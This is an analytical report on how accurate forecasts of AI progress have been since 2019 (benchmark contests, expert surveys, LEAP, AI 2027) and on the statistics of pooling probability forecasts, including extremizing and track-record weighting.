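Each forecast must use only what was public on its date. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasting, applies this rule to both the supplied data and anything a system looks up. It also separates out events from before a model's knowledge cutoff, because their outcomes may be in the model's training data. Researchers have the same problem when they choose a growth curve for a 2023 forecast already knowing how 2024 turned out, so they should settle on their methods before looking at the results.

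Reconstructing the old data may be the hardest step. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the records. It found that few records link a system's compute to its capabilities, that new versions of a benchmark don't always keep the old scale, and that many of the observations come from a few sources. The survey cue has even less data behind it, since there have been only four AI Impacts rounds and few of their questions have resolved.

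A combined forecast should have to beat the single cue that researchers would have chosen in advance. Beating the average score of its cues is too easy, because a simple average of their probabilities can never have a worse Brier score than that. For example, if one cue gives an event 40%, another gives it 80%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. A forecast of 60% gets a better score of 0.16.

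There are only eight half-years from 2023 to 2026, and questions within the same half-year share errors. If we count each half-year as one trial, the combined forecast would have to do better in at least seven of the eight before chance became an unlikely explanation (chance alone would produce that result about 3.5% of the time). A test on the existing record could therefore detect a large advantage from combining cues, but would probably miss a small one.

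## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since at least 2019, forecasters have made predictions about AI that resolve within a few years. They have mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. They have erred in both directions on money, public opinion and other effects outside the laboratory.

### The first contests

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, looking between six months and more than six years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. Their average log score was 0.70, where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions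 about quantities. About 70% of the final forecasts about AI still did better than a maximally uncertain forecast.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the platform Hypermind in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of maths contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported results of 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

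Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH, on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been an overestimate if Google had released Minerva a day later.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, but this doesn't explain much of the miss. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit, and the 50.3% reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

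Forecasts were more accurate in the second year. Steinhardt registered personal forecasts in July 2022, and the June 2023 results fell at their 41st percentile for MATH and their 66th for MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd about equal, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and then Hypermind. The MMLU result had again fallen far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. Two questions are very few for a ranking. The experts and superforecasters had also made forecasts only for 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt judged them against Metaculus's then-current forecasts for 2024.

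Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the MATH forecast, which was public from the start. The reasoning covered most of the improvements that turned out to matter but overlooked that bigger models would also train on more data. A forecast can be close to correct despite a mistake like that, but the same mistake could cause a larger error in a later forecast.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

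Those experts and superforecasters were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that later occurred:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
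| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters did poorly on AI, but across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, they were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Machines were capturing 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

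Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such a rule predicts well. Even so, the rule should be easy to beat for people who had spent months on the subject.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited the 421 people who answered its survey at the end of 2024 mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though mostly five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and 111 to 149 people did so for each question.

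| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
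| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The group predicted benchmark scores well. Two of its median forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was far off. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend in Cybench scores, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

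The accurate median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it fell between two groups that were both wrong. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a jump in the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Overreacting to o3 was easy. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote up the survey, for example, predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

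Some of the numbers are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the 40.7% and had never measured more than 18.7% for o3. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July.

Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue, and the outdated starting figure explains only part of it. They overestimated growth in public concern about technology, expecting it to rise about fivefold when it rose by roughly half. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had doubted that models would give much help to people without expert training who wanted to make such weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier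 score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time.

### Short-range skill and long timelines

Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group had made more aggressive benchmark forecasts. If we could use short-range accuracy to judge whose timelines to trust, one group should have done clearly better.

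The later group averaged +0.059 on the five benchmark questions and the earlier group averaged −0.014, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the later group was more skilled.

So a reader who thought the two views equally likely before the survey should still think so. The small gap in favour of later timelines isn't evidence for them, and the accurate medians don't show that the half of respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were right. Five related benchmarks over one year could easily fail to reveal a moderate difference in forecasting skill. Even a clear win for one side would have been hard to interpret, because people can agree on where benchmark scores are going and disagree about how much the scores mean. According to Epoch AI, how much they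 mean is a crucial disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts from Erdil would not be evidence for his long timelines, because they don't depend on benchmark scores rising slowly.

Questions about revenue or the share of work that AI does come closer to what such people disagree about. Epoch AI's comparison of the two groups did not include these questions.

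### Early results from LEAP

The monthly LEAP panel has run only since mid-2025, so few of its questions have reached their deadlines. AI has already passed the forecast on several questions. The experts' forecast for FrontierMath comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and their forecasts for coding and time horizons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and the institute's later report on timelines. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, is the source of the other forecasts and most of the results.

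| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
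| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding result is the most striking, since AI reached the experts' 2030 figure almost at once. But a reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the difference between the experts' 14% and GPT-5.2's 33% is about three problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which may refer to a different set.

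The result for work is less clearly an underestimate than it appears. The panel saw a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of a study. The revised estimate is a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who said 4% therefore expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from a comparable measurement, the share grew by only about 40% from 4.1%, so these panellists overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

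An interim list like this also overstates the share of forecasts that were too slow, because those can be proved wrong before their deadline. If someone forecasts $90 billion by December and revenue reaches $100 billion in July, the forecast was already too low. Todd forecast $225 billion for the revenue of frontier AI companies and suspects that this will prove too high, but it can't be counted as a miss until the year is over.

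The superforecasters' reputation for predicting slow AI progress may also be out of date. In spring 2026, their median date for an AI with an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AGI slightly sooner, in 2047 compared with 2050. Both AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. If we treat the experts' median answers as one person's forecast and include the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then, they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057.

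### Todd's scorecard

Todd's October 2026 review covers about 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done quite well by expecting the events these leaders promised within six months to happen in six to 18 months.

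In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and projecting where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. About three of those projections are on track, and three or four underestimated the pace of progress. Todd also made five formal forecasts for LEAP. Three outcomes fell within the forecast ranges, but the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too low. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly expected little visible effect on GDP and employment by now.

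Todd blames two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. METR's doubling times show how much this can lower a forecast. Time horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year at the rate since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, and about 17-fold at the rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time halfway between these, about 142 days, predicts sixfold growth, about a third of what happens if the fast trend continues.

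Forecasting a midpoint between the two trends was defensible given the evidence at the time. But if both trends are plausible, the forecast range should be wide enough to include them, and a narrow range around the midpoint leaves out both.

Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%. Since no score can exceed 100%, it works better to count doublings of the odds of solving a problem. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which takes the odds from 1 to 49 to about 2 to 3, or five doublings. Another 39 percentage points would give 79% at the end of 2026, while another five doublings would give 96%. AI had reached 94% by September.

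Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that forecasts made since then have been more accurate. One of them is for a time horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026. Todd says this seems on track, but METR's published series has not yet reached six hours.

### How far behind AI 2027?

*AI 2027* describes a sequence of events without giving probabilities, so its calibration can't be tested. The AI Futures Project, which published it, instead grades it by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. In August 2026, it estimated that events had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace overall, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Sixteen months after publication, events had therefore reached the scenario's 11th to 14th month, about two to five months behind.

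Todd counts this scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and it was also one of the most aggressive. But an average pace can hide large errors in both directions. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. AI was estimated to be speeding up software research less than the scenario assumed, partly because its authors had since lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one by the middle of 2026, which had not happened. Its authors were most wrong about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and respondents to the AI Digest survey made a similar error.

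The authors chose the measures and graded the predictions themselves, and in August they dropped the scenario's mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation. An outside grader using a fixed list from the start would give a more reliable figure. As Todd notes, the authors meant the scenario as their most likely single course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

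### The Millennium Prize problems

Forecasts have been most wrong about mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Todd reports that AI solved a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Few forecasters had expected anything of the kind, but they were answering different questions. LEAP's questions are in its *Wave 2* report (2025). The other two, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) and isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), are from Metaculus.

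| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists, and the Clay Institute accepts the solution | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 17 people on Metaculus | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 |
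| 230 people on Metaculus, November 2025 | AI solves whichever problem falls next | 38%, with no date |

The AI Impacts answer is the clearest failure, because it depends least on paperwork. The researchers' 50% date was almost thirty years away, and AI completed the task in 21 months. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, that median would imply about a 4% chance of success within 21 months. Their date was strange even when they gave it, because it was twelve years later than the same survey's date for HLMI, which would have to include mathematics.

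The LEAP forecast is harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. Before that, the solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. For AI to count as having "substantially assisted", five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important and that people probably could not have produced that contribution without AI.

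No proof from the autumn of 2026 can meet those conditions by the end of 2027, so the question will resolve No for that date. The experts' 10% forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had asked only whether AI would find a proof by then, the same forecast would score 0.81.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, knew about the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Other LEAP panellists also cited the rule. An expert who gave 10% or more had either missed it or expected a solution to be published before the end of 2025, so the median probably mixes beliefs about mathematics with beliefs about procedure. Even the 2030 question could resolve No, because the Clay Institute took seven years after publication to recognise the one earlier solution, and Todd writes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several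 years.

Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 and now calls this forecast "woefully off". If the forecast was an answer to LEAP's question, it will score well too. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require new ideas.

Some people did expect it. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving one of the problems, which press reports later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do it within a year and a half. OpenAI produced a solution about 20 months later. This fits Todd's rule about company leaders. In LEAP's comments, panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who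 had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems.

Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability have followed the same pattern. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes a podcast in which Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. By July 2026, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

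### Bias or miscalibration?

A forecaster is biased if their errors tend to go in one direction. An unbiased forecaster can still be badly calibrated, for instance by giving ranges that are too narrow. A biased forecaster should shift the whole forecast, and an overconfident one should widen their ranges.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges and the errors follow a normal distribution. If the ranges are the right width but centred one standard deviation too low, they contain only 60% of results, and nearly all the misses are above them. If the ranges are centred correctly but half as wide as they should be, they contain 48%, and the misses divide equally between the two sides. Both problems reduce coverage, so an analyst has to look at where the misses fall to distinguish them.

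Hypermind's 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU had medians that were too low and ranges that were too narrow. The AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts had much less of either problem. Their 80% ranges contained the result 557 times out of 684, or 81%, though Epoch AI may have used an earlier result of 66.3% for OSWorld. Four of the five medians were too low, two of them only slightly. For revenue and public concern, the ranges contained the result only 65% of the time, and the median was too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Shifting every forecast towards faster progress would have improved the revenue forecasts but worsened those for public concern, whereas wider ranges would have helped with both.

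LEAP's published medians can show only whether its forecasts tend to be too high or too low. LEAP also collects 25th and 75th percentile forecasts for many questions, so once enough of those questions resolve, the institute can check whether half of the results fall between the two.

The 684 ranges cover only five benchmarks, and the same new reasoning models raised scores on most of the five. The thousands of individual answers behind the other studies also concern only a handful of results. The AI Digest, LEAP and Todd results all come from 2025 and 2026, so one unexpectedly good method could have made the forecasts in all three look too slow.

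Forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress looks much weaker when counted by period instead of by question. They greatly underestimated benchmark progress in the year to June 2022, and again from late 2025 into 2026. But the best forecasters were about right in the year to June 2023, as was the median AI Digest respondent in 2025. A forecaster who now moves every prediction earlier to correct for 2026 assumes that the next period will resemble it. That correction would have made the best forecasts worse in two of these four periods.

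## Which ways of pooling forecasts work best?

No group of forecasters was the most accurate in every period, and nobody knows which will be most accurate in the next one. Pooling their forecasts avoids having to choose one group, but the pooled forecast depends on the pooling rule.

### Four rules and one example

Suppose three people give an Automated Coder a 10%, a 30% and a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date. The mean of these forecasts is 33% and the median is 30%.

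A third rule works with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of o = p/(1 − p), so the three forecasts become 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2. The geometric mean of n odds is:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Here the product is 1/14 and its cube root is about 0.415, which converts back to a probability of 29%.

The fourth rule, extremizing, pushes this result away from even odds by raising G to a power a greater than 1:

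pooled probability = G^a / (1 + G^a)

With a = 1.5, the odds fall to 0.267 and the probability to 21%.

The rules differ much more when one forecast is extreme. The last column of this table changes the lowest forecast from 10% to 1%.

| Rule | 10%, 30%, 60% | 1%, 30%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 30% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 16% |
| The same, extremized with a = 1.5 | 21% | 7% |

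Lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% barely changes the mean and doesn't change the median. It cuts the geometric mean of odds by almost half, because 1% is a much stronger claim than 10%. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the person who said 1% had good grounds for it.

The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds always lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if all the forecasts underestimate AI progress, the pooled forecast will too. Extremizing can move the pooled forecast outside that range, but it moves it away from 50%, which may be the wrong direction. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Extremizing with a = 1.5 would have made this forecast worse by lowering it to 0.4%, since AI did reach gold level by then.

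### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

A timeline forecast is a curve showing the probability of arrival by each year, so an analyst can average forecasts in two ways. One is to average the forecasters' probabilities of arrival by a given year, which produces a linear pool. The other is to average the years at which their curves reach a given probability, such as 50%.

Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2032, and another spreads it evenly from 2040 to 2048.

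| | 10% point | 90% point | Chance by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | Late 2028 | Mid-2046 | 50% |
| Averaging years | Mid-2034 | Mid-2039 | 0% |

Averaging years spreads all the probability evenly from 2034 to 2040, when both forecasters thought arrival was impossible. Averaging probabilities keeps both forecasters' ranges and gives no probability to the years between them.

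*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging years (or any other forecast quantity) gives a sharper result than a linear pool and preserves the shape of the curves if they all share one. This makes sense when forecasters agree about how the process works and differ only through small errors in judging when it will finish. It makes less sense when they disagree about whether AI research is about to speed itself up, because a compromise date may then fit neither theory.

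Averaging years also fails if a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive. If their cumulative probability levels off at 85%, they have no 90% date, so the group has no average 90% date either.

Taking the median avoids the choice because it gives the same curve in both directions. But with only a few forecasters, the median can be just one person's forecast. At all three published points, the median of the August 2026 forecasts for Automated Coder is Halstead's forecast. Moving Lifland's 90% date from 2070 to 2150 would not have changed the median.

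### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself, unless the forecasts are identical or one of them gets all the weight.

Suppose an event happens half the time and two forecasters each see a different clue about it. Each clue is right 80% of the time, and the clues' errors are unrelated. Each forecaster says 80% if their clue points to the event and 20% if it doesn't, so both are perfectly calibrated. In 100 cases, both will say 80% about 34 times, and the event will happen in 32 of those. Averaging gives 80% in these cases, but the event happens 94% of the time because two independent clues that agree are stronger evidence than one.

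A linear pool of calibrated distributions over dates is also too spread out, unless the forecasters always agree. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) explains this using the percentile of the forecast at which the true value falls. For a calibrated forecaster, every percentile is equally likely. In a linear pool, the truth's percentile is the average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts, so it can be very low only if it is low for nearly every forecaster. Disagreement makes this too rare, so the truth lands near the middle of the pool too often.

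This extra spread is a flaw when forecasters are calibrated but useful when their ranges are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have worked so well in practice. Extra spread would have helped Hypermind's forecasters in 2022, but the AI Digest respondents didn't need it for their benchmark forecasts.

Gneiting and Ranjan also study a way to correct the spread, the beta-transformed linear pool. It averages the forecasters' curves and then bends the result:

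F(t) = B(w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t))

B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. If both are 1, B changes nothing and F is the ordinary average. If both are 3, B leaves 50% where it is and turns 80% into 94%, which is almost exactly the correction needed in the example with two clues. It also turns the 33% mean of the first example into 21%, the same answer as extremizing.

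*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this formula to the time until a weather event, which is mathematically the same kind of forecast as an AI timeline. But estimating α, β and the weights requires past forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters have many of these, but none exist for the AI milestones that matter most.

### When extremizing helps

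The correct power a depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share. In the example with two clues, both forecasters give odds of 4 to 1 and the correct odds are 16 to 1, so a should be 2. If both had seen the same clue, the correct probability would still be 80%, so a should be 1, and extremizing to 94% would make the pool overconfident.

Timeline forecasters are much closer to the second case, since many of them look at the same METR graph.

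Extremizing also makes the pooled forecast worse if the forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the two clues are independent but right only 70% of the time, and each forecaster wrongly treats their clue as 90% reliable. When both say 90%, the event happens about 84% of the time. The average is already too high and should be moved towards 50%, but extremizing with a = 2 would raise it to almost 99%.

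A less obvious problem is that extremizing moves away from 50%, which is correct only if 50% was a sensible starting point. If everyone began at odds of O₀ and then saw independent evidence, the correct pooled odds are:

O = O₀ × (o₁/O₀) × (o₂/O₀) × … × (oₙ/O₀)

Each bracket is the factor by which one person's evidence changed the odds. With the earlier forecasts of 10%, 30% and 60%, if all three people started from 50%, their combined evidence supports a probability of 7%. If they all started from 10%, it supports 85%, because one person had no evidence that changed that estimate and the other two had evidence that raised it.

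Forecasters rarely state their starting points, which vary widely for AI timelines. Someone who begins with how rarely technologies transform the economy starts with a very low probability, while someone who begins with the trend in time horizons may start with a high one. Without knowing these starting points, an analyst can't tell whether to adjust the pooled forecast up or down.

Gneiting and Ranjan point out that forecasters would ideally pool the evidence itself and make a new forecast from it. They quote earlier researchers who say this is usually impossible because there is too much data, companies keep some of it confidential, and experts can't always identify what their opinions rest on. All three problems affect AI forecasting. Anthropic's redactions to the METR report, for example, keep some of the evidence confidential.

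### The mean and the median in the 2023 survey

Adamczewski considered pooling the answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers with the geometric mean of odds, but found that it didn't work because, for nearly every year, many of the respondents' fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. The geometric mean multiplies the odds together, so a single 0%, which has odds of zero, makes the product zero regardless of the other forecasts. A 100% has infinite odds, and if both occur in the same year, the product is undefined.

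Some of these extreme values come from respondents' answers, but others come only from gamma curves that fit those answers badly. The rule that gives extreme forecasts the most weight would therefore be the most affected by these fitting errors.

An analyst can avoid zeros by replacing every forecast below some limit with the limit itself, but the choice of limit then largely determines the answer. Suppose three people say 0%, 30% and 60%:

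| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 4% |

Adamczewski tried various limits on the survey data but rejected this method for a headline result because the choice of limits is so subjective. The trials did show that the mean strongly discounts extreme opinions. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with every forecast limited to between about 9% and 91%. Adamczewski finds that much discounting excessive, since the survey's questions include probabilities of 10% and 90%.

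That leaves the mean and the median of the probabilities. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median starts out below the mean and later overtakes it. For example, most respondents give FAOL a very low chance by 2040, but a minority give it a high one, which raises the mean and has little effect on the median. Most respondents think FAOL is nearly certain by 2500, but a minority still doubt it, which keeps the mean below the median.

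This makes the mean curve extremely wide. For FAOL, it reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. As long as more than a fifth of respondents are close to 0%, the mean can't reach 80% even if everyone else is at 100%, whereas the median reaches 80% once half of the respondents do.

Adamczewski prefers the median, with very low confidence, and only because it gives the same answer in both directions. The mean seems better for anyone preparing for early arrival. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, the minority's early dates should get their share of the probability, and the median discards most of it. The far end of the mean curve deserves less attention, because dates such as 2843 depend on how the fitted curves behave centuries beyond anything most respondents considered.

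### Weighting by track record

The methods discussed so far give every forecaster equal weight. The best-known method for giving better forecasters more weight comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. Risk analysts have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

In Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. For each question, an expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest estimate, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest estimate. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, or zero if the score is below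 a cut-off. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

These weights can be very unequal. With 20 test questions, an expert whose results split 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four intervals matches the ideal and gets a calibration score of 1, while one whose results split 4, 6, 6 and 4 gets about 0.006. If their ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would get about 170 times the second's weight.

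Timeline forecasting lacks suitable test questions. No forecaster has a track record of predicting when HLMI will arrive, so the questions would have to be about nearer events such as benchmark scores. In the AI Digest survey, people with short and long timelines differed little in accuracy on such questions. Forecasting errors on AI questions also tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, 20 questions are worth about seven independent ones. With seven, the same pattern of misses would score about 0.23, and the better expert would get only about four times as much weight. Treating all 20 as independent would give one lucky forecaster almost all the weight in the pool.

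A simpler approach is to choose a good team and weight its members equally. Metaculus does this in its contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. It ranks the bots on questions that the professionals don't answer, then combines the ten best into a team. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this team scored −0.26 per question against a team of ten professionals, where 0 is a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. The team of all 274 bots therefore typically gave the right answer about 11% less probability than the professionals did, and the smaller team gave it about 0.3% less.

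A bigger pool can be worse if most of the additional members are weak. Wilson compares teams rather than pooling rules, so the contest doesn't show that the median is the best rule. But choosing members only by their accuracy on other questions of the same kind made a difference of almost 12 points. Timeline forecasters would need a comparable set of questions to select a team this way.

The small gap between the two main teams could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Since the teams nearly tied, the bots may have gained more from pooling than the professionals did. One possible reason is that Metaculus lets the professionals see each other's forecasts, which would make their errors more alike.

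### Giving forecasters different evidence

An organiser can also try to make forecasters' errors less alike before pooling their forecasts. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* with three copies of a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each question came with up to 30 documents. The researchers gave all three copies the most relevant half and divided the rest among them. The copies made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again.

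Li and colleagues model each forecaster's error as a mixture of a part from shared evidence and a part from private evidence. If s is the share of public evidence and the two parts have equal variance, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is:

r = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

When all the evidence is public, the correlation between forecasters (r) is 1, and three forecasters provide no more information than one. When half of it is public, r is 0.5, and by the formula for correlated sources, three forecasters provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

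These are the Brier scores for several versions of the experiment, where lower is better:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Half the evidence shared, two rounds | 0.178 |
| All the evidence shared, two rounds | 0.193 |
| 30% of the evidence shared, two rounds | 0.191 |
| Half shared, three rounds | 0.196 |
| Half shared, one round with no discussion | 0.206 |
| Half shared, two rounds, but no exchange of reasons | 0.211 |

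Splitting the evidence among the copies helped only when they explained their reasons to each other. Without discussion, the split-evidence pool did slightly worse than a single copy that saw all the evidence and answered directly (0.201). Discussion can recover some of what each forecaster knows, which averaging alone can't do.

The best version averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so much of its lead over the version with fully shared evidence could be luck.

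Li and colleagues also used another pooling rule that averages the logarithms of the odds and weights each forecast by its distance from even odds on that scale. For forecasts of 10%, 30% and 60%, this gives 17%. The rule beat equal weights in their experiment (0.178 against 0.196), where the more extreme forecasts were more often right. In a pool on AI timelines, it would give the most influence to the most certain forecasters, and there is no track record to show that they are right more often.

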